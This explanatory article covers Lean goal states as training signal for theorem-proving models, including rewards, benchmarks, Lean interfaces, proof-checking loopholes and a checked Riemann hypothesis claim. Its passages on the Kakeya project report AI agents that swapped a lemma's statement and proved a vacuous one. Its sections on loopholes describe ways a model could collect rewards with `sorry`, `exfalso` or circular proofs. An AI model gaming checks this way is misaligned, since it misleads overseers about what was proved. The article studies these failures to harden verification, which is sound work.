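# Proof assistant goal states as step-level supervision for theorem-proving models

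## Goals, tactics and the two kinds of reward

A proof assistant is software that checks mathematics written in a formal language. The user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and the software either accepts the proof or shows where it fails. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are among the best known. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check results whose proofs are too long or delicate for a referee to check reliably, engineers use them to prove that programs meet their specifications, and machine-learning researchers use them to train language models that write proofs.

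A proof assistant checks whether a finished proof is correct, and after each step of an unfinished one it also prints exactly what remains to be proved. This printout is meant to help human users keep track of the proof. It also provides automatic feedback on each step of a long piece of reasoning, without anyone having to pay a mathematician to write it. Developers of theorem-proving models use it as training data, as a guide to search, as a reward and as a source of easier problems.

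### A proof in four steps

Proofs in Lean usually consist of tactics. A tactic is a command that replaces a goal with zero or more simpler goals. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. *Proof mode*, a page of the Rocq manual, calls these two parts the conclusion and the local context. The goal state, which Lean's documents also call the "tactic state" or "proof state", is the list of all goals left at a given point in the proof. When the list is empty, the proof is complete.

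Take two arbitrary statements p and q, and a hypothesis, named hp, that p holds. The task is to prove "p and (p or q)". In Lean, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the theorem and a proof look like this:

```
theorem demo (p q : Prop) (hp : p) : p ∧ (p ∨ q) := by
  constructor
  exact hp
  left
  exact hp
```

Each tactic changes the goal state. The sign ⊢ separates the hypotheses from the statement to prove.

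| Tactic | Goals left afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `hp : p ⊢ p ∧ (p ∨ q)` |
| `constructor` | `hp : p ⊢ p` and `hp : p ⊢ p ∨ q` |
| `exact hp` | `hp : p ⊢ p ∨ q` |
| `left` | `hp : p ⊢ p` |
| `exact hp` | none |

A proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B, so `constructor` turns one goal into two. Lean treats the first goal on the list as the main goal, and most tactics act only on that one, so the first `exact hp` ("this is exactly what hp states") closes p and leaves "p or q" unchanged. Proving an "or" requires proving only one side. The tactic `left` chooses the left side, p, which hp also proves. As the tactics run, they build a formal proof object, which is checked separately by the kernel, the small program inside Lean that must be correct for its proofs to be trusted. Rocq's equivalents are `split` for "and" and `left` and `right` for "or".

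Now suppose that the third step is `right` instead of `left`. Lean runs it without complaint and reports one remaining goal:

```
hp : p ⊢ q
```

In general, p does not imply q. If p is "2 is even" and q is "3 is even", the hypothesis is true and the goal is false, so no sequence of tactics can close it. This goal state is a dead end, meaning that the proof assistant accepted the steps leading to it but no proof can be completed from it. The theorem is still true, and it can be proved by going back one step and choosing the other side.

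The tactic `right` would have worked as well as `left` if there had been another hypothesis, hq, stating that q holds. Whether a step is good therefore depends on the goal state where it is used, and the fact that Lean raised no error is only weak evidence that the step is good.

### How a language model writes a proof

A language model can produce the four lines above in two ways. It can write one tactic at a time. Lean prints the goal state, the model reads it and proposes a tactic, and Lean runs the tactic and prints the new goal state. This repeats until no goals remain or the budget runs out. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, works this way. Alternatively, the model can write the complete proof in one pass, without seeing any goal states, and then submit it to Lean. This is called whole-proof generation, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from DeepSeek, is a well-known example.

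Kripner and Straka (2026), who present a small open prover of the first kind in *NanoProof*, explain that a one-pass model never sees the goal states and must work them out for itself to know which tactics make sense next. To write the last `exact hp` of the example, the model must know that `left` has just turned the goal into p. Keeping track of the goal is trivial in a four-line proof but much harder in one of four hundred lines. The large practical advantage of the one-pass method is that any language model can use it without special machinery, whereas the step-by-step method needs prepared training data and a tight connection to Lean. Many recent systems fall between the two methods, writing a long stretch of proof, reading Lean's error messages and revising.

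In a step-by-step prover, the policy is the model's probability distribution over next tactics, given the goal state. For the goal "p or q", an untrained policy might assign 40% each to `left` and `right` and spread the remaining 20% over useless commands. After training, these probabilities depend on the available hypotheses.

The policy's distribution covers infinitely many tactics, since tactics take mathematical expressions as arguments. An early Lean prover from OpenAI had to show that a certain expression in factorials is always a perfect square. Its model proposed `use n + 1`, which gives n + 1 as the number whose square equals the expression, and routine algebra completed the proof. The main reason to use a language model as the policy is that it can generate such steps, which no fixed list of tactics would contain.

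The value estimate is the model's prediction of how likely a goal is to be proved, or how close it is to being proved. A good estimate is near its maximum for the goal p when hp is available, and near its minimum for the stranded goal q. Kripner and Straka train a single network to do both jobs, and its value estimate predicts how many levels of proof remain below the goal. The value estimate can be badly wrong, unlike the goal state it is based on.

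### Rewarding the finished proof

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. A procedure outside the model gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training shifts the model's probabilities toward attempts that earned high rewards. This doesn't require a correct proof in advance, only a reliable way to recognize one, which proof assistants provide.

The obvious choice is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the whole proof is accepted: 1 if Lean takes it, 0 if not. Its great merit is accuracy. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes the verdict as binary, with no partial credit, and also automatic and deterministic. A model cannot collect the reward with confident prose or with a proof that is right apart from one gap. (It can still collect it for proving a theorem that someone stated wrongly,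 which turns out to matter.)

The policy rarely earns the reward of 1 on long proofs, which are the interesting ones. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps and the policy picks a workable tactic 80% of the time, which is rather good. The chance of getting all 30 right in a row is 0.8 to the power of 30, or about one in 800. At 50% per step, it is about one in a billion. Search and backtracking improve these odds a lot, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with the length of the proof.

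A run of failures also teaches nothing. In the basic form of the method, each attempt pushes the model's parameters in the direction that would make that attempt more likely, with a force proportional to its reward:

update ∝ average of (reward × gradient of log-probability of the attempt)

If every reward in the batch is 0, the update is also 0, so an attempt with 29 correct steps contributes no more to training than one that failed on the first line.

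Rewarding success has a milder version of the same defect, since the reward for an accepted proof goes to all of its steps, including the pointless ones. Such steps are common. Kripner and Straka ran a program that deletes redundant tactics from the proofs their system had found, and it shortened 59% of those longer than one tactic in a representative run.

To deal with the rarity of successful proofs, OpenAI's researchers collected statements of graded difficulty, let the prover solve the ones it could, retrained it on those proofs and repeated the cycle. After eight rounds it reached 41.2% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, where the previous best was 29.3%. In a two-player game such as Go, the difficulty rises automatically because the opponent improves along with the player. Theorem proving has no such opponent, so someone has to find easier theorems when the available ones are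 too hard.

### Rewarding single steps

The other remedy is to use step rewards, which are training rewards given to single steps, also called process rewards or dense rewards. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to maths problems. They found that a reward model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers alone.

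With a proof assistant the labels need no people. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field, describe one recent method that takes Lean's record of which tactics ran properly, and where the first failure came, and feeds it back as reward. On the running example the two kinds of reward compare like this:

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Lean's response, step by step |
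|---|---|---|
| `constructor`, `exact hp`, `left`, `exact hp` | 1 | accepted, accepted, accepted, accepted |
| `constructor`, `exact hp`, `right`, `exact hp` | 0 | accepted, accepted, accepted, error |
| `exact hp` | 0 | error |

The step check can tell the second attempt from the third, but the outcome reward cannot, even though the second is one word away from a proof. However, the step check reports the error at the fourth step, when the mistake was the third step, `right`, which a human teacher would have marked. Lean's labels are easy to produce and exact, but they measure something different from what Lightman's labellers judged. Much of the research on step rewards tries to close the gap between checking that a step is legal and judging whether it helps.

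Supervision from proof assistants is worth the trouble, even though human labels address the better question, because labelers must be able to follow the argument, and people who can are scarce even now. Jiang and colleagues report on a round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, in which thirty specialists had to referee five systems on just ten problems written up in ordinary mathematical prose. The organizers gave incorrect solutions negative marks to discourage submissions that would waste referees' time.

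AI agents can also write formal proofs faster than people can read them. In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a formalization of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a statement about sets that contain a unit segment in every direction. The finished library has about 650,000 lines of Lean. They estimate that an engineer reading 10,000 lines a day would need two months to read a project of that size. In the last stretch, the AI agents wrote at two to five times that reading pace.

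A proof assistant's check is very useful to a supervisor who may not understand a step, because it works either way. It gives the same answer every time, regardless of how well the argument is written. Jiang and colleagues argue that a learned judge's score or critique of an argument is weaker evidence than a proof assistant's check.

The Kakeya project also shows that Lean does not check whether a statement is the intended one. One agent could not prove a lemma, so it replaced the statement with a stronger one, which was not provable either, and a mathematician caught the change in review. In another case, the Lean version of a proposition contained a condition that nothing can satisfy. An agent proved it, since anything follows from an impossible assumption, and Lean accepted the proof. Asher and colleagues consider corrections to statements the most consequential thing that people did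 in the project. They conclude that human reviewers should stop reading intermediate steps and concentrate on definitions and main theorems. That seems right for formal mathematics, where software checks the steps, but it does not help with an argument that exists only in English.

### The benchmarks and where they stand

Three sets of formal problems serve as the usual yardsticks.

- **miniF2F** has 488 statements, half for development and half for testing, mostly from school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the original statements were wrong, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) and other recent work use corrected versions.
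- **ProofNet** has 371 undergraduate-level examples, each pairing a theorem and proof in ordinary language with a formal statement.
- **PutnamBench** takes its problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, started with 640 theorems translated by hand; the Lean version now has 672.

Scores are usually given as pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, and they depend heavily on k. If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem, it has a 47% chance of solving it within 64 attempts and is practically certain to within 8,192. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9% on miniF2F with 8,192 attempts per problem. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover released a few months later, has a reported score of 88.1%, nearly the same, with only 32 attempts.

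The number of attempts, k, has recently become a less meaningful measure. In a thread on Lean Zulip (2026), the chat forum of Lean's users, one participant objected that a model has no well-defined number of attempts if it can call Lean, read the error and try again as often as it likes. The results for Leanstral 1.5, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, support this objection. With k fixed at 8, it solves 44 PutnamBench problems when each attempt is limited to 50,000 tokens (word fragments) and 587 when the limit is 4 million.

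That 587 out of 672 comes from Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), published on 2 July, which gives a cost of about $4 per problem on PutnamBench and also claims 100% on both halves of miniF2F. Mistral AI noted that some provers ranked higher but cost more or received hints in natural language. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the company's system of that name solved all 672 problems by 25 August, at an average of $74 per problem and $1,469 for the most expensive. By the end of September, Asher and colleagues found five systems listed with a perfect score, and Mistral AI had marked Leanstral 1.5 as deprecated. When the benchmark came out in July 2024, a co-author reported on Lean Zulip (2024) that all the methods tested had together solved only one problem in Lean.

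These are mostly the developers' own figures, though checking a proof in Lean makes a false claim easy to expose. Mismatched problem statements and memorization deserve more attention. Aleph's run found 28 PutnamBench problems, about 4% of the set, whose Lean version did not match the English, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. Models may also have memorized solutions, since the problems date from 1962 to 2023 and their solutions are easy to find. Memorization is less of a concern for the December 2025 Putnam exam, which Axiom's prover received on the day. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports Lean proofs for all 12 problems, 8 of them within the exam time.

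ProofNet is no longer part of the comparison, since neither Mistral AI nor *Pythagoras-Prover* reports a score on it. FATE-X leaves more room for improvement, as Leanstral 1.5 solves 34 of its 100 doctoral-level algebra problems.

The perfect scores can't be used to measure how much a prover gains from goal states, because the systems behind them differ in size, tools and spending. NanoProof, a small model, reads the goal state before every tactic and solves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems at pass@16. It outscores HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier system of the same type, with roughly one-ninetieth of the computation. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models of this kind could keep up with large general ones given the same amount of computation.

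## How goal states are read out, and what an accepted step guarantees

Lean produces goal states as a by-product of building proofs. Each tactic adds a piece to an unfinished formal proof, and the goals are the gaps that remain. This explains most of the uses and limits of goal states as supervision.

### Goals as gaps in a proof term

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". This object is called a proof term, an expression that combines hypotheses and known theorems according to a few basic rules. For example, the rule `And.intro` takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns a proof of "A and B". `Or.inl` takes just a proof of A and returns a proof of "A or B", and `Or.inr` does the same with a proof of B.

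When Lean runs a tactic, its elaborator (the part that translates what the user writes into terms) works out which piece of the proof term the tactic stands for and inserts it. Wherever the tactic leaves something open, the elaborator puts a metavariable, a placeholder that later steps must fill in. Each metavariable has a type, which is the statement still to prove, and a list of hypotheses that may be used to prove it. Together these make up a goal. For the four-line proof of "p and (p or q)", the term grows like this:

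| Tactic | Proof term so far | Metavariables still open |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `?a` | `?a : p ∧ (p ∨ q)` |
| `constructor` | `And.intro ?b ?c` | `?b : p` and `?c : p ∨ q` |
| `exact hp` | `And.intro hp ?c` | `?c : p ∨ q` |
| `left` | `And.intro hp (Or.inl ?d)` | `?d : p` |
| `exact hp` | `And.intro hp (Or.inl hp)` | none |

Lean then passes the finished term to the kernel, which works out the term's type from the basic rules and compares it with the theorem's statement. The kernel checks only this term, not the tactics that produced it, so a bug in a tactic can waste the user's time but shouldn't produce a false theorem. Lean can also export the term to a file, which lets other programs repeat the check.

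The elaborator records its work in info trees, whose entries are tied to positions in the source file. Each tactic's entry contains the goals before and after the tactic and the metavariable assignments needed to print them. When a user puts the cursor on a line of a proof, the editor finds the entry for that position and displays its goals. A program can read the same entries across a whole library and collect millions of pairs of a goal state and the next tactic. Errors and warnings go into a separate list, each with a position and a severity.

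Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, compares the display to a game board, where the user sees the goals and hypotheses and makes moves by applying tactics. A language model gets the board only as text, and the text leaves things out. By default Lean doesn't print the types of numerals, so this goal is ambiguous:

```
⊢ 1 / 2 = 0
```

It is true for natural numbers, where Lean's division rounds down, and false for real numbers. In longer proofs, the hypotheses usually show which type is meant, since Lean prints the type of every variable, but a model that reads only the line above cannot tell which.

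### Connecting a model to Lean

Lean's editor display is made for people, so provers use separate programs that exchange goal states and tactics with Lean. Three common ones are the Lean REPL, LeanDojo and Pantograph.

A REPL, or read-eval-print loop, reads a command, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next one. Morrison (2023) announced a "primitive" version for Lean in *REPL for Lean 4*. The client sends Lean source code and, if the code builds on an earlier environment (everything defined up to that point), that environment's number. The REPL returns Lean's messages, the number of the new environment, and every `sorry` in the code with its goal state. `sorry` is a Lean placeholder that closes a goal without proof. In an example from *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, on Lean's package index Reservoir, the `sorry` has the goal `⊢ Nat` and the proof-state number 0. A prover can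 therefore submit a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, get the opening goal state back, and send tactics to that numbered state. The REPL can also process a whole file and return every tactic in it with its goals.

To start an interaction with LeanDojo, the client names a theorem that already exists in a code repository. LeanDojo opens the theorem's file at the right place, so the surrounding definitions and imports are available. The client then sends a tactic and the state to run it on. LeanDojo returns a new state, an error or a notice that the proof is finished, and it has a separate result for proofs abandoned with `sorry`. A single interaction may take up to 600 seconds by default, according to LeanDojo's *Source code for lean_dojo.interaction.dojo*.

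Stanford researchers built Pantograph for search programs. A program applies each tactic to a specific goal in a numbered state, so it can work on the goals in any order.

| Interface | The client sends | The client gets back | Returning to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean REPL | source code, or a tactic and a state number | messages, gaps with their goals, new state numbers | reuse an earlier number, or load a saved file |
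| LeanDojo | a theorem in a repository, then a tactic and a state | a new state, an error, "finished" or "given up" | run a tactic on an earlier state |
| Pantograph | a statement, then a tactic, a state and a goal | the goals of the new state | reuse an earlier number, or load a saved file |

All three keep old states in memory, so backtracking takes very little computation. After the mistaken `right` in the running example, a prover sends `left` to the state before it. *lean-gym*, a bare-bones interface of the same kind, contrasts this with most reinforcement-learning environments, where the user has to replay the whole path to return to a position. Lean's data structures are persistent, so a tactic creates a new state and leaves the old one intact.

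Moving a state to another process is harder. In a June 2025 thread on Lean Zulip, a user complained that loading a saved REPL state took 3 seconds instead of the expected 0.01, because the REPL reloaded Mathlib, the community's large library of formal mathematics. At that rate, a search that loads 10,000 states spends more than eight hours loading them. The printed goals also don't contain enough information to resume a proof. In 2023, Mario Carneiro posted a prototype on Lean Zulip that lets a user interrupt a proof and continue it in a separate command. Its saved record includes the tactic framework's internal state and the elaborator's settings. The alternative is to store only the list of tactics and rerun them from the start, which is simple but slow for long proofs.

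Newer tools are aimed at AI agents that edit whole files. Beam, a beta-stage tool on Reservoir, can run Lean code speculatively and list a file's gaps, errors and incomplete proofs.

### Goals that share a metavariable

The goals of the running example are independent, since nothing done to prove p affects the goal "p or q". This isn't always so. Consider the statement that some natural number is above 3 and below 5:

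```
example : ∃ n : Nat, 3 < n ∧ n < 5 := by
  apply Exists.intro
  constructor
```

A proof that something exists needs an example of it and a proof that the example has the required property. `apply Exists.intro` postpones the choice of example and puts a metavariable, `?w`, in its place. After `constructor` has split the "and", three goals remain:

```
⊢ 3 < ?w
⊢ ?w < 5
⊢ Nat
```

The last goal just asks for a natural number, the value of `?w`. Suppose the model now closes the first goal with a proof that 3 < 10. Lean accepts the step and sets `?w` to 10 everywhere, which also disposes of the request for a number. One goal is left:

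```
⊢ 10 < 5
```

The list has gone from three goals to one, but the remaining goal cannot be proved. A proof that 3 < 4 would have left `⊢ 4 < 5`, which is easy to prove. In both cases the second goal changed even though no tactic was applied to it. Goals linked in this way are called coupled.

Coupled goals, which share a metavariable, can't be judged separately. For example, `3 < ?w` is provable with `?w` = 10 and `?w < 5` is provable with `?w` = 0, but these proofs can't be combined because they give `?w` different values. Search programs save a great deal of work by proving goals separately, but this is only safe when the goals share no metavariables. Pantograph sets the other goals aside while the program works on one of them. When the program brings them back, they contain any values it has chosen in the meantime.

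A prover can often avoid the problem by naming the number at the outset. The tactic `use 4` leaves no metavariable behind, but the model must choose the number before the conditions on it appear. That is trivial in this example, but in analysis it is very convenient to leave a constant open for a while, because the right value often emerges only at the end of an estimate.

### What an accepted step proves

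When Lean accepts a tactic, it has built a piece of proof term with gaps in it. Such a piece works like a function that turns proofs of the new goals into a proof of the old one. If G is the old goal and G₁ to Gₙ are the new ones, and they share no metavariables, the step establishes

G₁ and G₂ and … and Gₙ together imply G

This holds if the kernel accepts the piece. The converse is not guaranteed, because G may be true while one of the new goals is false, and then the proof cannot be completed from those goals.

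The tactic `right` in the running example does this. Lean accepts the step because q implies "p or q", and it won't report that q is unprovable unless someone runs a search for a counterexample. No program can detect dead ends reliably for all of mathematics, since no general procedure decides whether an arbitrary goal is provable.

Other accepted steps leave the goal exactly as hard to prove as before. For example, the tactic `rw [or_comm]` swaps the two sides of an "or", turning "p or q" into "q or p". A second `rw [or_comm]` restores the original goal, so a model could repeat the tactic until its budget ran out without triggering an error.

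The extreme case is `exfalso`, which replaces the goal with `False`. Lean accepts it for any statement, because a proof of `False` would prove everything. But unless the hypotheses contradict each other, the new goal cannot be proved. A model rewarded only for accepted steps could earn rewards by using commands like these.

Counting the remaining goals doesn't fix this. For example, `constructor` splits the goal "A and B" into two goals, but the split is still clearly progress because each new goal is simpler than the old one. The step also can't turn a provable goal into a dead end, because "A and B" is provable exactly when A and B both are.

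| Step | Goal before | Goals after | Change in number of goals | Can the proof still succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `constructor` | `p ∧ (p ∨ q)` | `p` and `p ∨ q` | +1 | yes |
| `left` | `p ∨ q` | `p` | 0 | yes |
| `rw [or_comm]` | `p ∨ q` | `q ∨ p` | 0 | yes, but it is no closer |
| `right` | `p ∨ q` | `q` | 0 | no |
| `exfalso` | `p ∨ q` | `False` | 0 | no |

A rejected step also shows only that a particular command failed on a particular goal. The idea behind the step may have been sound, since a command can fail because of a misspelled theorem name.

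The guarantee is much stronger when a step closes a goal. After the first `exact hp`, p is proved, and later mistakes elsewhere in the proof can't undo that. A prover can keep the finished part and discard the rest. Even a failed attempt can therefore contain steps that are known to be correct, as long as the goal they closed wasn't coupled to one that is still open.

### From "no goals" to a checked proof

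An empty goal list normally means that the proof is complete. This is reliable enough for a human user who goes on to compile the whole file, but riskier for training a model. Reinforcement learning rewards anything that passes the check, so a loophole that works once will soon turn up in many proofs.

The most obvious loophole is `sorry`. It empties the goal list and produces a warning rather than an error, so a training program that checks only for errors will accept the result as a proof. Lean also often inserts a hidden `sorry` itself when part of a proof contains an error. It reports the error and continues, so that the user can see several mistakes at once. The error message is then the main sign that something is missing, and the proof will look complete if the training program doesn't receive that message.

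A similar account circulates about DeepSeek-Prover-V2, some of whose proofs supposedly passed because Lean 4.9 failed to report an error. That account remains unconfirmed, but there is good evidence of comparable faults in the tools around Lean. In April 2025 Matěj Kripner, co-author of *NanoProof*, posted several false theorems on Lean Zulip that the Lean REPL had accepted. One of them was:

```
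theorem self_application : 1 = 0 := by
  rw [self_application]
```

This proof uses the theorem to prove itself. Lean makes a theorem's name available inside its own proof because legitimate recursive proofs need it. Here `rw` uses the claim that 1 equals 0 to rewrite the goal as 0 = 0, then closes it automatically. When Lean processes the whole theorem, it rejects the proof because the recursion never ends. The REPL's tactic mode skipped that stage. Kim Morrison replied that proofs built tactic by tactic in the REPL never went to the kernel, and suggested submitting the complete theorem as a command instead. *lean-gym* doesn't check for circular proofs either, and the example run in its documentation is circular.

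Time limits cause the opposite error, in which a good step counts as a failure. A tactic that needs 11 seconds fails under a 10-second limit but may succeed on a faster machine. Lean's own limit is more consistent because it counts memory allocations instead of seconds. However, it applies to the whole theorem, so tactics that each succeeded when run separately can still exceed it when Lean compiles them together.

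A proof can also get past the kernel by adding an assumption. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a proof of a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 displayed with blue checkmarks. The proof relied on `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by compiling a program, running it and adding the answer as an axiom (a statement accepted without proof). It exploited a mismatch between the logical definition of one of Lean's substring functions and its compiled code. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code gave the entire original string. The proof used both results to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

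The kernel had checked the proof correctly on the assumption that the compiled answer was right. The command `#print axioms` reveals this assumption by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on. For this theorem, it printed Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth that came from `native_decide`. It would also reveal a `sorry`. The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

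A careful training program therefore uses the goal states to guide the model, but doesn't give the final reward just because the goal list is empty. It first compiles the complete theorem from scratch, reads all the messages, and checks the list of axioms. It should also check that the model hasn't altered the statement, which a tool called Comparator is designed to do. Comparator takes a trusted file with the intended theorem and a second file with the submitted proof, and checks that the two theorems are identical and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Lean's own leaderboard for AI provers uses Comparator to verify submissions automatically.

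### Checking a proof of 17 million lines

These precautions had their most prominent test in November 2026. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood "trivial" series, have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers.

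Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no conventional paper. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments in the archive. A draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. An engineer reading 10,000 lines of Lean a day would need more than four and a half years to read the archive. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so at first the case for the proof depended almost entirely on software.

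The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the verdict. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the communities had checked that the problem was correctly formulated, that the code compiled, that the theorem proved was the expected one, and that the proof was valid.

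Maier describes the technical checks in more detail, drawing partly on a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. Many of them close one of the gaps described above:

- A text search found no `sorry`, no new axioms and none of the shortcuts that bypass the kernel.
- The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- The archive's copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, byte for byte, so nobody had quietly changed a definition.
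- Lean's own checker went through every module again and accepted all of them.
- Four kernels written independently of Lean's also accepted the exported proof.

The export matters because Lean source files can run programs during compilation, and a malicious file could try to tamper with the check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, which such code could not reach. The joint statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) says that two of the independent kernels, con-leche and con-ron, are also each backed by a formal argument that, assuming set theory, no false proof can get past them.

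Independent kernels were especially important here because some of the archive's tactics skip the checks Lean usually makes before a proof reaches the kernel, so the kernel was the only safeguard for those parts.

The communities announced their verdict before all the checks had finished. Their joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But according to Maier, the official kernel was still running over the full export on the morning of 22 November, as was the kernel stage of the official Comparator run. The statement may refer to the module-by-module check, which had finished. Four other kernels agree, so there is little doubt about the proof itself.

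That still left the question of whether the theorem was really the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean cannot settle, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out. Fortunately, Mathlib already had a formal version, from the project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. It is short enough to read:

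```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but functions in Mathlib have a value everywhere, so the definition explicitly excludes 1.

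Two separate comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is this statement and not a redefined version of it. Members of the community also read the underlying definitions by hand, which no tool could do for them. The definition predates the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the task easier. Maier reports that the new proof, combined with an existing formalization, also yields Robin's inequality, and that the combined result passed a full Comparator run. Robin's inequality is a statement about the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so a formal statement that failed to capture the hypothesis would be unlikely to imply it.

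Even in prominent cases, the formal statement may not match the problem. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of quantum physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) argues that the Lean code released for it proves a weaker kind of existence than the prize problem demands. Alpöge's claim about the "generalized" Riemann hypothesis covers only one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and not the broader families that people often include under that name.

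On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). A shorter proof would help it gain that acceptance. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, writes that one team has already compressed the archive to about 76,000 lines. If that newspaper report is right, the new version is less than half a percent as long as the one that every kernel accepted.

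## Learning from recorded goal states: the next tactic and the distance to a proof

Anyone with a finished proof can run it through Lean again and save the goal state before each tactic. The recording gives every state two labels, at no human cost beyond the proof itself. One label is the tactic that came next. The other is the number of steps left: in a proof of n steps, the state after step k has n − k to go. The four-line proof of "p and (p or q)" gives these examples:

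| Goal state | Next tactic | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| `hp : p ⊢ p ∧ (p ∨ q)` | `constructor` | 4 |
| `hp : p ⊢ p` and `hp : p ⊢ p ∨ q` | `exact hp` | 3 |
| `hp : p ⊢ p ∨ q` | `left` | 2 |
| `hp : p ⊢ p` | `exact hp` | 1 |

The next tactics train a policy, and the step counts train a value estimate.

### Imitating the next tactic

A policy trained on next tactics learns by imitation. For each goal state, training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the tactic the proof's author used there. Training minimizes the sum of −log p(tactic | goal state) over all recorded steps.

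Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained a language model called GPT-f in this way. They worked in Metamath, a formal system in which every step applies an earlier theorem and specifies which expressions replace its variables. Metamath's main library supplied about 3 million steps from 38,000 theorems. The library's proof that 3 + 2 = 5, for example, uses the rule that A = B and B = C imply A = C, with 4 + 1 as B. The goal doesn't mention 4 + 1, so a prover has to come up with it, and the recorded steps contain many examples of such choices.

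GPT-f proved 56.22% of the held-out test theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. Imitating proof steps explains only part of the improvement. On a separate validation set, a 774-million-parameter model trained only on proof steps proved 31.58% of theorems, and 42.56% when it was pretrained on web text, code and mathematics papers. The rest of the improvement came from a value estimate and a larger search budget.

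Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, applied the method to Lean but soon had too little data. A model trained on human-written tactics reached its best validation score after 1 billion tokens and then began to overfit. Their solution, PACT, extracts more training examples from the same proofs by using the proof terms. A single tactic can perform many small steps, and the proof term contains all of them, while a recording of tactics contains only the states before and after the tactic.

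Suppose the whole proof in the running example were written in one line, `exact ⟨hp, Or.inl hp⟩`. The recording would then contain only one state and one tactic. PACT goes through the term piece by piece and works out which goal each piece proves. For `Or.inl hp`, it reconstructs the state `hp : p ⊢ p ∨ q`, which the recording doesn't contain. It then builds nine extra prediction tasks from such pieces. In one, the model reads the state and predicts the next lemma, here `Or.inl`. In another, it fills a hole in the term. In others, the model predicts which hypotheses the piece uses or what name the theorem has in the library.

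With these tasks mixed into its training, the model proved 48.4% of 3,071 held-out theorems, up from 32.2%, and could train on 71 billion tokens before overfitting. To check whether any measure against overfitting would have done as well, Han and colleagues tried dropout, a standard one, but it only brought the tactic-trained model to 33.6%. Oddly, the two tasks most similar to tactic prediction helped less (40.0%) than the other seven (46.0%).

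Imitation has a further weakness in a large library. Tactics often name an existing lemma, and the goal state doesn't contain that name, so the model must have memorized it. In *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) recorded 217,776 tactics from Lean's mathematical library, of which 129,243 used at least one existing lemma or definition. Their prover, ReProver, therefore searches the library before it writes a tactic. One network compares the goal state with the available lemmas, and a second reads the state together with the best matches and generates the tactic. The first network is trained on the lemmas that human authors used and on wrong answers from the same source file, which are harder to distinguish from the right ones than random lemmas are. LeanDojo also identifies which lemmas are accessible at each point, cutting the average number of candidates from 128,000 to 33,000.

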